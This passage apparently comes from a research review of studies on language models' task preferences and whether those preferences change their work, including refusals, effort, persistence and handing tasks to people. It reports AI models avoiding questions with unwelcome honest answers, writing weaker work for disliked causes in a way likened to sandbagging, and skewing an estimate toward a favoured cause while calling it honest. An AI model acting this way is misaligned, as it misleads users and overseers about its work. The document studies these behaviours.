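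Leisure questions ranked first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of Elo points. Requests to explain a concept came next, followed by troubleshooting. Requests for product recommendations and ethical judgments ranked low for all 20 models. The gap between a model's highest- and lowest-ranked categories was typically more than 600 points.

"Leisure" is too strong a word for this category, because the natural answers to its questions resemble what models write when given no subject. A system trained to predict text may pick such a question because it has a likely answer ready, much as a phone keyboard suggests the words its owner types most. The fungi question is also a request to explain a concept, a category that ranked second. Llama, a language model, wrote the leisure questions, while people wrote the others. Its instructions were to imitate the messy style of real users, but the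 study also found that models favour well-written questions, so authorship could have affected the result. Questions made in the same way from human-written essays would be a useful control.

The models' behaviour in "free time" also makes general laziness an unlikely explanation. When they could only write, a labelling model classed 84% of their 400 essays as contemplative, and the most common themes were memory and attention. When they had a computer and web access, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. The more capable models used more tools and took more turns, although they could have ended the session at any time. A system that avoided effort in general would presumably have stopped early.

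Wang and colleagues then used a larger set of 514 questions to study what made individual questions attractive. Each model labelled the questions on 15 features, and the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column below shows their pooled estimates, converted into the chance that a model would choose a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

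| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |
| An honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| High risk that an answer does harm | −120 | 33% |
| An answer could be very helpful | +204 | 76% |

The second row describes questions whose honest answer the asker would probably not want to hear. All 20 models avoided them. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy. Older chatbots flattered their users, and the researchers suggest that training against flattery may have turned the tendency into this less obvious form.

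This is closer to declining work than the choice between lists is. An agent that reviews a manager's budget and has some choice over what to cover could spend its time on the formatting and not mention a gap in the forecast. But the experiment doesn't show that agents do this, because the models were allowed to pick either question and no user went without a promised answer. General caution about sensitive subjects could also explain the result, although the researchers estimated the effect of harmful questions separately. The models didn't avoid everything unpleasant either, since they tended to favour questions from people who sounded distressed.

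The labels are another weakness, because each model judged whether a question had an unwelcome answer and then chose whether to answer it, and the 20 models agreed only moderately on those judgments. When Wang and colleagues used each question's most common label instead, the main pattern held, but the estimates for obscene questions and unwelcome truths changed more than most.

The third experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional work. The models favoured tasks from professional, scientific and technical services and avoided those from real estate, retail, and finance and insurance. Manufacturing and health care ranked near the middle. The models agreed with one another less about tasks than about questions. Across pairs of models, the median correlation between rankings was 0.53 for business sectors and 0.79 for question categories.

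Tasks from one sector may share other features, such as length or the need for spreadsheets, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have chosen based on those. The results therefore don't show that language models dislike real estate work. The prompt also said that reference files for some tasks would arrive only later, which may have made those tasks harder to start. To save money, the researchers cut each answer off after 300 tokens, so none of the models had to finish a long piece of office work, though they didn't know this.

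### Why a low rank is not a refusal

The Bradley-Terry formula predicts choices only from the difference between two tasks' scores, so adding 1,000 points to every task would leave all the predictions the same. The scale therefore has no natural zero to mark the point below which a model would rather do nothing.

Wang and colleagues did not offer their models the option of doing neither task, so their results show which work the models rank lowest but not whether they would turn it down. Suppose a model rates metaphor-writing at 300 and invoice checking at −300. It would choose invoice checking over doing nothing 97% of the time if it rated doing nothing at −900, but only 15% of the time if it rated doing nothing at 0. Its choices between metaphor-writing and invoice checking would look the same in both cases.

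Researchers can set the zero point of a preference scale by adding an opt-out to the list of tasks. Anthropic did this by giving Claude Opus 4 pairs of invented tasks that varied in difficulty, subject, type and likely effect on the world, and telling it to complete whichever it preferred. Some of the tasks were opt-outs, such as "Do nothing" and "Discontinue this interaction". Anthropic calculated Elo ratings for the tasks over 75 rounds of comparisons and used the average rating of the opt-outs as its baseline.

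Opus 4 rated 87.2% of the harmful tasks below the baseline, but only 7.9% of the tasks with a positive effect. It rated about 90% of the positive and neutral tasks combined above the baseline. Anthropic concluded that most of what people ask Claude to do is in line with the model's preferences, but warned that such behaviour is sensitive to training and context and may reveal nothing about the model's welfare.

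Opus 4 rated the remaining tenth of the harmless tasks below doing nothing, so an employer would want to know what they were. The system card's five examples of low-rated tasks don't help to identify them, because all five are seriously harmful, such as designing a lethal virus or sabotaging nuclear power plants. But even when a harmless task is rated below doing nothing, the rating doesn't predict that the model would refuse it in ordinary use. Anthropic had told the model to do whichever task it preferred, so choosing "Do nothing" followed the instruction, whereas an invoice agent told to check invoices would disobey its instruction by doing nothing.

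Opus 4 also preferred open-ended tasks such as "Do anything you like" to specific ones, and had a weak preference for easier tasks. It showed no consistent preference between subjects or types of task. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' later finding of large differences between categories of question, although Anthropic used different types, including broad ones such as knowledge recall and creative generation.

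A later Anthropic model seems to have leaned towards harder work. *Task Preferences*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test with 3,600 invented tasks, again presented in pairs. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of the models' choices. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty of any model in the comparison. It was also the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks with more agency, meaning complex work with room to explore.

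A preference for complex work fits the tedium result, since routine jobs would rank lower. Evidence from Opus 4 suggested a preference for easy tasks, but this did not hold for Mythos Preview, so finding out what a particular model prefers requires testing that model.

### How consistent the choices are

A model's choices amount to a preference only if they are reasonably stable. One test is to look for cycles, in which a model picks sorting over conversion, conversion over metaphors, and metaphors over sorting. A model choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three tasks, because two of the eight possible combinations of results are circular.

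Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that more capable models have stronger and more coherent preferences. They asked models to state their preferences between described outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in choices that the models had to act on. On the Quora questions, they found that more capable models had preference cycles less often (a correlation of −0.67) and had stronger preferences between individual questions.

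The evidence from the office tasks is weaker because of position bias. When the options are in random order, a model that always picks the first one will produce as many cycles as a model that chooses at random. When the researchers excluded models with a strong position bias, the correlation between capability and cycles on office tasks weakened to −0.25, which is not significant. On the Quora questions it remained stronger, at −0.60.

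Wang and colleagues defend the full results by arguing that circular choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair as a description of behaviour, but the cause matters for the claim that capable models have firmer preferences. A model could improve its score just by learning to ignore the order of the options, without caring more about any of them. Wang and colleagues also cite 2026 work by Yamin and colleagues, who tested revealed preferences separately and found only moderate coherence.

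Forcing a choice can also make indifference look like a preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Mind the Gap* with 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They ranked the values for each model by asking it which of two values mattered more. They then ranked them again by the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas and compared the two rankings.

The researchers ran the test with forced choices and then let models answer "equal preference" or "depends". In the abstract comparisons, even the most decisive model gave a neutral answer 48.2% of the time, and some models gave almost nothing else. Leaving those answers out made the models' stated values a better guide to their forced choices in the dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the value rankings from the comparisons and the dilemmas rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7, presumably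 because only its stronger preferences remained in the ranking from the comparisons. But when the models could also give neutral answers in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they made too few definite choices to support a ranking.

Mahajan and colleagues studied values in hypothetical dilemmas, not tasks that a model then had to do. Their result still affects how to read the task experiments, where a model that was indifferent between two questions had to pick one anyway. A large Elo gap doesn't rule out indifference, because the score measures how regularly a model makes a choice, not how much the choice matters to it. Someone who doesn't care about pen colour may still pick blue over black every time, and will use a black pen without complaint if it is the only one available.

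Researchers could test whether the tedium gap is more than this by letting models answer "either" when they choose between a list of 40 temperatures and a list of 80. They could also give the model a reason to choose the longer list, such as saying that the user would slightly prefer it. If the model still picked the short list, its preference would be strong enough to compete with helpfulness, but if it switched, the office would have little reason to worry.

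### Whether the preferences are "emergent"

Wang and colleagues describe many of these preferences as emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain them. Models choose tedious work less often, even though developers reward them for doing it because customers want to hand it over. They choose questions about abstract subjects over practical tasks such as programming, despite heavy training on practical tasks. They also avoid real estate, although nobody has an obvious reason to train them to do so.

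The argument shows that developers probably didn't intend these preferences, but training could still have caused them. A habit of choosing the list with fewer chances to go wrong, for instance, could be a case of goal misgeneralisation. A model may also have picked up an aversion to dull work from the human writing it was pretrained on.

The natural way to test where a preference comes from is to compare a finished model with its base model, the version that exists after pretraining and before any training as an assistant. A preference for metaphors over sorting comes from human text if the base model already has it, and from the later training if it doesn't. Wang and colleagues had no access to base models, which they list as a limitation of their study. Without this comparison, calling the preferences "emergent" mainly means that nobody has found their cause.

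Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, made this comparison for a different preference. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, Nguyen gave them an unfinished message to continue instead of asking them to choose a task. In the message, a user offers the model two tasks, one harmless and one harmful, and says a coin toss will decide between them. The text breaks off just before the user reports the result. A neutral predictor should give heads and tails equal probability.

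The base models gave each side of the coin a probability close to 50%. Most of the finished models gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task. That probability was about 83% for the finished version of Qwen 2.5 14B and about 54% for Llama 3.1 8B. The assistant's preference had affected these models' predictions of what somebody else would type, making the predictions less accurate.

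Nguyen could also see when the preference appeared, because the developers of OLMo, a family of open models, release versions from each stage of training. OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct did not show the preference after the first stage of assistant training but did after the second, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. A sister model built mainly for reasoning went through the same stages without acquiring the preference. The answers in its pairs were ranked by quality of reasoning, while those used for the Instruct model were ranked by how an assistant behaves in conversation.

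Developers deliberately train models to be harmless, so Nguyen's result can't show where tedium aversion comes from. But nobody trained the models to expect coins to land in favour of harmless tasks. Someone who saw only the finished model might have thought that bias was emergent, but it had an identifiable source. Repeating the experiment with sorting and metaphors in place of harmless and harmful tasks would test the claim about tedium directly.

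Training can change which tasks a model chooses even if it never rewards the model for any task. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented news articles, research papers and forum threads about how people use AI. Each set of documents covered the same situations but gave the users a different motive. In one set, most users wanted to help others, and in another, most wanted to exploit others.

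The researchers then gave each copy the kind of forced choice that Wang and colleagues had used, between tasks that would benefit the user, a third party, the model itself or nobody. The original model favoured helping the user over helping a third party, scoring 1.57 on the study's measure. The copy given text about exploitative users scored 0.15, so the preference had almost disappeared. The pattern was less clear in an OLMo model.

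The copy also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while no other version did so for more than 2%. When it could choose between helping fully, helping within limits, asking for clarification and refusing, it helped less with harmless requests than the original model did, scoring 0.79 against 0.87. The documents had described users without specifying which tasks an assistant should prefer. A developer who looked only at the rewards to explain a task preference could therefore miss its cause, which may be something the model read about its users.

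## Whether task preferences change the work a model does

A model could rank invoice checking last among a hundred tasks and still check invoices as carefully as it does anything else, just as many bus drivers would rather be gardening but drive well. A measured preference matters to the accounts office only if it changes whether the model does the work, how long it keeps trying or how good the result is.

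Several experiments published in 2026 tested whether a model's preferences affect its work, mostly by keeping the task the same and changing who would benefit from it. The preferences were very good predictors of the model's advice and fairly good predictors of its refusals. Their effects on the quality of its work were small, inconsistent or too weak to detect.

### Who benefits from the work

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed leading models from two companies. The researchers asked each model which of two possible donation recipients it preferred, for all 2,556 pairs of 72 recipients. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. This ranking closely matched the one derived from the paired choices, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92,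 where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers then started new conversations in which a simulated user asked for help and nobody told the models to act on their preferences.

When the user asked which of two recipients to give money to, the advice closely followed the model's own ranking, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. This is unsurprising, because asking a model which option to choose is nearly the same as asking which it prefers. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues acknowledge may have given the models permission to use their own views.

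Refusals are more relevant to declined work. The models often refused to give this advice, so the researchers' software repeated each request until it got an answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more repeats for recipients they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. When both recipients in a pair ranked low, refusals rose by more than expected from the two effects separately.

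A preference may not have caused those refusals. Developers train models to be careful about contentious subjects, and that training might lead a model both to rank a contentious organisation low and to refuse requests involving it. Slama and colleagues point out that their correlations don't establish a cause.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with the recipient. Three of the models called the choice a personal decision in 96% to 99% of their refusals for the recipients they liked best, but in 51% to 61% for those they liked least. For the least-liked recipients, these models more often said they had to stay neutral. The user had asked the same kind of question each time, so a model's stated reason is an unreliable guide to why it refused.

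Slama and colleagues tested the quality of work with yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claimed to be in a competition and promised to donate any winnings to a named recipient. Two models answered slightly more accurately for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite tendency, and two showed no clear relationship. The effects were tiny even where they were statistically significant. One model's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred recipients to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. That difference would mean about 60 extra mistakes in 10,000 invoices, which the office would struggle to notice.

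Refusals on the reading questions were just as inconsistent. One model refused more often when a recipient it disliked would benefit, another refused more often when it liked the recipient, and two never refused.

The last test used 53 general assistant tasks and 16 hacking challenges, all longer jobs that required tools. Each model worked for its five favourite recipients and its five least favourite. None did significantly better for its favourites. Slama and colleagues warn that they had too few runs to detect a small effect, but a large one had a good chance of showing up because the test compared the two extremes.

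The researchers offer two explanations for the weak results. Training in helpfulness may suppress preferences when a user needs a task done, so the preferences could resurface where that training is weaker. Or the rankings may reflect shallow associations that affect the opinions a model gives when asked but little else. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, partly because the researchers kept the models' reasoning to a minimum and so measured quick responses rather than deliberate ones.

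All of these preferences were about who benefits. The passage and the question stayed the same whichever organisation would receive the money, so the results don't show whether a model reads less carefully when it would prefer not to read.

### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

A yes-or-no question leaves little room for extra effort, so *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) used writing tasks, which a model can do adequately or very well. The paper tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, on persuasive essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese.

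The researchers first ranked each model's preferences by making it choose between outcomes, such as saving the lives of 60 giant pandas or adopting a particular tax policy. On average, the rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back for checking. Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for an imaginary competition. For one version, the prize was the sponsor's funding for an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and for the other, funding for an outcome from the bottom third. Three judge models compared the entries without seeing the prizes.

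Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, excluding ties, that the first-named version won (50% would be chance).

| Difference between the two prompts | Share won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome, against a less preferred one | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
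| Request for maximum effort, against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful cause, against no cause | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no reliable difference for any model on any task. A small effect could still exist, since the interval reaches 53.6% and the judges called more than half of these pairs a tie. A plain request to try harder lengthened the reports on technical failures by an average of 66 words, compared with fewer than two for a preferred outcome.

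The models could have written better entries, since asking them for effort produced entries that beat their standard ones. But when Zhou and Ackerman compared those same standard entries with entries written for a preferred outcome, theLatter won 48.6% of the time, so the models did not write better for outcomes they preferred. Letting them reason before they wrote the essays didn't help either. Larger gaps between the two outcomes did not produce steadily larger effects, although the tenth of pairs with the widest gap had the highest win rate, 57.3%. In many pairs, one outcome saved more lives than the other, so the null result covers sensible preferences as well as odd ones.

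The prompts may have weakened the incentive. They told the model to focus solely on the topic and not to mention the sponsor or the funding, which a model could take as an instruction to ignore the prize. If so, it should have ignored harmful prizes too, but its writing got worse when those were offered.

Zhou and Ackerman removed open refusals before they compared entries written for harmful causes, so the models had apparently agreed to the task and then written something weaker. The researchers liken this to sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell their models to avoid this kind of reduced effort. But developers probably train models to reject the causes the researchers picked, so the weaker writing may be a trained refusal that shows up as poor work. The result is weak evidence about tasks that are merely dull.

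### Trying again when a payment fails

In an appendix to *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) report a third experiment, on persistence, which they describe as exploratory. They gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a Bitcoin wallet and told them to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as UNICEF or the animal charity The Humane League. The tool for sending money always returned an error. The tools for checking the balance and looking up addresses failed half the time, which made the fault look more realistic. The researchers ran the test 50 times for each recipient and counted how often the model tried to send the money before it gave up.

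In separate conversations, each model rated from 0 to 100 how much it would like each recipient to get a $10 donation. All three models tried more often for recipients they rated higher. The correlation was 0.62 for Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini.

Each of those figures is based on only about 15 recipients. By a rough calculation, the true value behind a correlation of 0.50 from so few could be anywhere from about zero to 0.8, so the agreement between the three models is stronger evidence than any one result.

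A user would find the difference very hard to spot. In one run, Opus 4.8 tried three times to pay The Humane League, waiting between attempts, and then stopped. It reported that all three attempts had failed and that no money had left the wallet, and it offered to keep trying. An office would want an agent to stop this way, but the user couldn't tell from the report whether another recipient would have got a fourth attempt.

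Opus 4.8 and Gemini made the most payment attempts when the instructions let them choose the recipient. In 68% of those runs, Gemini was still trying when the researchers stopped it after 300 turns and about 149 attempts. Both models tried less often when the researchers assigned them the same recipients they had chosen, so Betley and colleagues conclude that having a choice adds to persistence. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect. Another possible explanation is that a model free to pay anyone can switch to a new recipient after an error, and each switch gives it a reason to try again.

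### Why the results may differ

Betley and colleagues found at least a hint of a motive, but Zhou and Ackerman found none. One difference between the tests is how directly the work produces the preferred outcome. In the wallet test, the next attempt might deliver the money, whereas in the writing competition, the model had to write a better essay, win, and then rely on a sponsor to bring about the outcome.

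The main experiments in *Value Leakage* fit this explanation. In one, a user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and adds that a bet will send money to a good cause if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one run, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was 40 million or lower. Claude Opus 4.6 began at 54 million and revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while a summary of its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The estimate determined where the money went, as the advice did in Slama and colleagues' experiment.

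The tasks also differ in how much they leave to the model's discretion. A reading question has a right answer, and training rewards the model for finding it. No rule sets how many times to retry a failed payment, so a slight preference can affect when the model stops. An invoice agent comparing two totals also has a right answer to find, but it has to use its own judgment about how long to search for a missing purchase order. If preferences affect office work at all, they seem more likely to affect decisions about when to give up.

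Trained caution could also explain the wallet result. All three models refused to pay a charity linked to Hamas, and GPT-5.5 refused to pay the Trump campaign in 47 of 50 runs. Betley and colleagues excluded open refusals, but a model close to refusing may also give up early. Trained caution would then lead it to make fewer attempts for the recipients it rates low, much as harmful causes got weaker essays. Repeating the test with only uncontroversial recipients, such as 20 charities of the same kind, would show how much of the correlation remains.

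The experiments also used different models. Zhou and Ackerman left out the most advanced ones because of their cost, and preferences may have more influence in those. Running the writing competition on Opus 4.8, or the wallet test on the seven cheaper models, would show whether the difference comes from the models or the tasks.

### Preferences about the task itself

An office that uses a model to check invoices needs to know whether the model does worse work on tasks it ranks low. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Motivation in Large Language Models*. They asked five models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do each of a wide range of tasks. The models then did the tasks, and the researchers used a language model to grade the results. The models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, were old by 2026 standards.

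Models tended to rate coding tasks high and repetitive ones low, and when a model rated the same task twice, the two ratings had an average correlation of 0.88. When models later had to choose between two tasks and do the one they picked, the task they consistently chose had a rating about 12 points higher on average. Models also tended to do better work on tasks they had rated higher. A model's rating before the task had a correlation of 0.31 with the grade for its effort and 0.33 with its overall performance.

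Ability could explain much of that link. One of the repetitive tasks was to count from 1 to 1 billion, which no model can do in a single reply. A model that gives such a task a low rating and then does it badly may simply have predicted its own failure. Nahum and colleagues found that the ratings depended partly on how well the model expected to master the task, along with interest and value. Ratings given after the task correlated more strongly with performance (0.41), as one would expect if the model was partly judging what it had just written.

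Another experiment in the study avoids this problem by keeping the task the same and adding a sentence before it. Promises of money and other encouragements had mixed effects on the work, but effort and performance fell when the sentence said that the task was probably too difficult for the model and that there was "no point in trying hard". That sentence is close to an instruction not to bother, though. As with the request for maximum effort in the writing competition, the result shows that models respond to what people tell them about effort, which is different from working badly because they dislike the task.

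The tedium experiment by Wang and colleagues does not show how carefully a model works through an assigned list. The researchers also measured effort by the amount of text a model produced, and they acknowledge that exertion might involve more than that. A direct test would give a model tasks it ranks high and tasks it ranks low, matched so that it is equally able to do both, and count its mistakes on each.

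### What would make a preference the system's own

If that test found more mistakes in the low-ranked tasks, people would want to know whether the preference was the model's own. Its origin in training can't settle this, because human preferences come from genes, upbringing and advertising, and we still consider them the person's own. It is more useful to ask whether the preference is now stable, whether it motivates the model, and whether it is independent of instructions.

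Stability is the easiest criterion to satisfy. The models in these studies gave much the same rankings when researchers asked again or asked in another way. Motivating force is harder, as the writing competition shows. A ranking looks more like an opinion than a desire if it predicts 94% of a model's choices but has no detectable effect on how well the model writes.

The third criterion rules out preferences that exist only because a prompt asked for them. If an agent avoids invoices because the office wrote "you hate invoices" in its standing instructions, that preference doesn't count. Slama and colleagues' models passed a mild version of this test, because nobody had asked them to favour the recipients they preferred. A stricter version checks whether the preference persists when the model is told to set it aside.

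Betley and colleagues ran a test similar to the stricter version, in which a group of friends visiting Los Angeles asked a model to pick between two activities completely at random. The picks still correlated with the tastes each model had stated in other conversations, at 0.82 for GPT-5.5 on a high reasoning setting and 0.46 for Opus 4.8. When the models had a tool that flipped a fair coin, their picks had almost no relation to their tastes, whereas a person who badly wanted to do one of the activities might have found a reason not to flip the coin.

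These picks may not have reflected the model's tastes at all. The activities included skydiving and strip clubs, so a model might have been steering the group away from trouble. When the researchers compared the two explanations, the models' stated tastes usually predicted the picks better than their ratings of what would be good for the user did, but for Opus 4.8 the ratings were the better predictor.

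A model can also fail to follow an instruction because it isn't able to. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They asked models how likely a patient was to have an illness and, separately, what diagnosis they would give. From the two answers, they worked out how much more weight each model gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm.

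The idea is simple if we ignore the option of deferring the decision, which the study also allowed. Let p be the probability of illness, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Diagnosing illness then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and ruling it out has an expected cost of pM. A consistent model should diagnose illness when

p > F / (F + M).

A model that starts diagnosing illness at p = 0.2 therefore treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm. If a doctor tells it that a miss is nine times as bad, it should switch at p = 0.1 instead. Yamin and colleagues found that every model they tested had trouble adopting the error weights it was given. A model that stayed at 0.2 would meet the third criterion, but it might do so only because it is bad at turning a ratio into decisions.

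The models also had trouble describing the trade-offs that their own decisions implied. This makes it harder to apply another account of ownership, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1971. On his view, a desire is fully someone's own if they want to be moved by it. An addict may crave a drug but wish the craving had no power over them. We could ask a model whether it endorses its preference for metaphors over invoices, but training shapes that answer too, and if a model misdescribes its own trade-offs, its reports about whether it endorses them are unreliable.

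### Desires by function, and desires as role-play

Many philosophers hold that a state is a desire for something if it combines with beliefs to make an agent seek that thing, whatever the agent is made of. Daniel Dennett set a looser standard, under which a system has desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. Nahum and colleagues take this kind of approach, studying motivation through behaviour and leaving inner experience aside.

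Zhou and Ackerman found that their models repeatedly chose an outcome but didn't work any harder to bring it about. This weakens the case for inferring desires from such choices, since a desire would affect effort as well as choice. The researchers conclude that forced choices don't reveal the kind of desires that motivate animals, and that an alarming preference found this way isn't necessarily a safety concern.

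A defender of the functional view could answer that many human desires are this weak. Someone may sincerely want pandas to survive and still not write a better essay for a panda charity. A desire only has to produce some suitable action, and extra attempts at a payment might count as one.

Other philosophers and researchers see such statements as role-play. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in *Nature* in 2023 that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character. On this view, the network continues the text as a helpful assistant would, and it says that it enjoys metaphors because that suits the character. They still thought role-play could be harmful, since a system playing a character bent on survival could do the same damage as one that really wanted to survive.

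A human actor has desires apart from the role, such as wanting to be paid. If a language model has nothing comparable, the character's preferences may be the only ones present, and someone who defines desires by their function could accept that the character has desires. The two views then lead to much the same prediction about the invoices. They differ over what should happen when the character changes, which researchers can test.

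### A preference that changes with the character

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and gave each task a score based on those choices. They then searched for a weighted sum of the activations that would predict the score:

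predicted score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of activations, w a list of weights and b a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If the activations for a task lie further along it, the model should be more likely to choose that task.

On tasks the researchers had held back, the predicted scores correlated with the real ones at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The method still worked well on whole topics that the search had left out. It also did better than a similar formula based on a separate model's summary of what each task was about, which suggests that the direction captures more than the subject.

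Gilg and colleagues tested whether the direction helps produce Gemma's choices or only predicts them. They added the direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The chance that Gemma chose a task rose from about 1% with a strong push against it to about 99% with a strong push in its favour. Pushing in a random direction had no effect.

The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character. They took 500 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart on the same topic, and supplied answers that complied. Gemma's internal ratings were on average 4.52 points higher for the harmless versions when it was the ordinary assistant, but 1.15 points higher for the harmful ones when it played the evil character. The formula based on the text alone gave the harmless versions higher ratings in both cases, so the wording of the conversation doesn't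 easily explain the reversal.

A model told to be evil predictably acts as if it likes harmful tasks. The experiment also found that the same internal direction, identified by studying the helpful assistant, marks what the evil character prefers. The direction seems to mean something like "favourable to whoever is speaking". Pushing the model along it changed the choices of all six characters the researchers tried, and in open conversation it appeared to make the evil character more evil.

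Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences shared by all of a model's characters. Such preferences might be expected if the characters were masks on a single hidden agent, as some people think. The evidence has limits, though. The interventions that worked in Gemma had no comparable effect in the larger Qwen model. When the researchers compared Qwen's ordinary assistant with a version trained further to behave like a sadist, the formula for one was almost no help in predicting the other's preferences. Characters' preferences may be more separate in larger models, or when the characters are created by training.

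For Gemma at least, both philosophical views are partly right. A state inside the model represents tasks as better or worse and helps cause its choices, which is much of what the functional view requires. But the ratings belong to a character the network plays, since the same network can reverse them when it plays a different one. Gilg and colleagues suggest that if anything here could have welfare, a character with fairly consistent preferences is a better candidate than the network that can play all the characters. They do not claim that either is conscious.

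"The model's own preference" is therefore best read as the preference of the assistant character that the model plays by default. It can be stable as long as that character stays in place, and can even persist despite some instructions. But it still depends on the prompt, because a prompt can replace the character. This limits the comparison with people. A lawyer may argue for a client she dislikes, but a new job description would not change what she likes.

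Even a small change to a prompt can shift a model's preferences. When Gilg and colleagues told the models "you adore cheese", the internal ratings of tasks about cheese rose, and the models chose those tasks more often. An office could presumably make its agent more likely to choose invoice checking by describing the agent as an auditor who loves tidy ledgers. But the agent might not check the invoices any more carefully. Judging by the results of the writing competition, the office might do better to ask it to be careful.

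## When an AI passes work to people

Suppose the invoice agent can't find the purchase order for an invoice. It could search the office's archive itself or email a clerk. Emailing may be the right choice if the clerk knows where the order is. But if the agent emails just because that is easier for it than searching, it is declining work by passing it to someone else. The worry that AI would leave people the jobs nobody wants is about this happening on a much larger scale.

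### When handing work over pays

Suppose a search of the archive costs the agent 2 points in computing time, and finding the order costs the clerk 5 points in time and irritation (these numbers are invented). The office pays the clerk's salary either way, so the agent's objective charges it nothing for an email. An agent that maximises its score will hand over a task whenever

price it pays for human time < its own cost of doing the task.

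Here the agent loses 2 points if it searches the archives itself and none if it emails the clerk, so it emails the clerk, whether or not it dislikes searching archives. The agent saves 2 points and the clerk loses 5, a net loss of 3. The clerk's burden would affect the decision only if the objective included it, and this objective leaves it out, just as the earlier one rewarded volume and left out care.

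If the office deducts 5 points from the agent for each email, the agent does the search itself. Any deduction above 2 points would have the same effect here, but one equal to the real burden on the clerk also works when the search is harder. The table compares an easy search with one in which the agent loses 8 points.

| Price of an email | Search costs the agent 2 | Search costs the agent 8 |
|---|---|---|
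| 0 | Emails the clerk, net loss of 3 | Emails the clerk, net gain of 3 |
| 5 | Searches | Emails the clerk, net gain of 3 |
| 10 | Searches | Searches, and misses the gain of 3 |

Too large a penalty for asking people also discourages useful questions. In the off-switch example, asking a human was worth 6 to the agent and its best alternative was worth 0, so a penalty above 6 would have stopped it from asking.

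If the agent did dislike archives, searching them would be a greater burden to it. Suppose the dislike adds 4 points to the easy search, for a total of 6. The agent would then email the clerk even if the email counted as 5 points. That is a bad result only if the dislike isn't a real loss to anyone. If the loss is real, the email spares the agent 6 points and burdens the clerk with 5, a net gain of 1. If it isn't, the email spares only 2 points, a net loss of 3. Which calculation is right depends on whether language models have welfare, which nobody knows.

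### Agents without bodies

An agent that can't do a job at all can't weigh hiring a person against doing the job itself, so it will pay for human help as long as the job is worth more to it than the price. In several of the best-documented cases of AI hiring people, the AI couldn't do the job itself.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an early case. For about a month, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates the safety of AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the prompt, they instructed the model to make a profit and told it that people at Andon Labs could restock or inspect the shop for an hourly fee but would answer questions for free. An agent that cared only about profit would therefore limit the paid visits but have no reason to limit its questions.

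The model asked people to restock the shop because it had no hands, and it showed no sign of trying to avoid physical work. On the morning of 1 April 2025, it even promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't fully understand what set off this confusion.

In 2026 Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna a real shop to run in San Francisco, which the company had leased for three years. Moneywise reports that Luna had a $100,000 budget and instructions to turn a profit, and that it wrote job listings, held interviews and hired two people to serve customers and run the store. Blooloop's *Andon Market* quotes the company as saying that Luna knew it needed them. At Andon Labs' café, the lead agent advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026).

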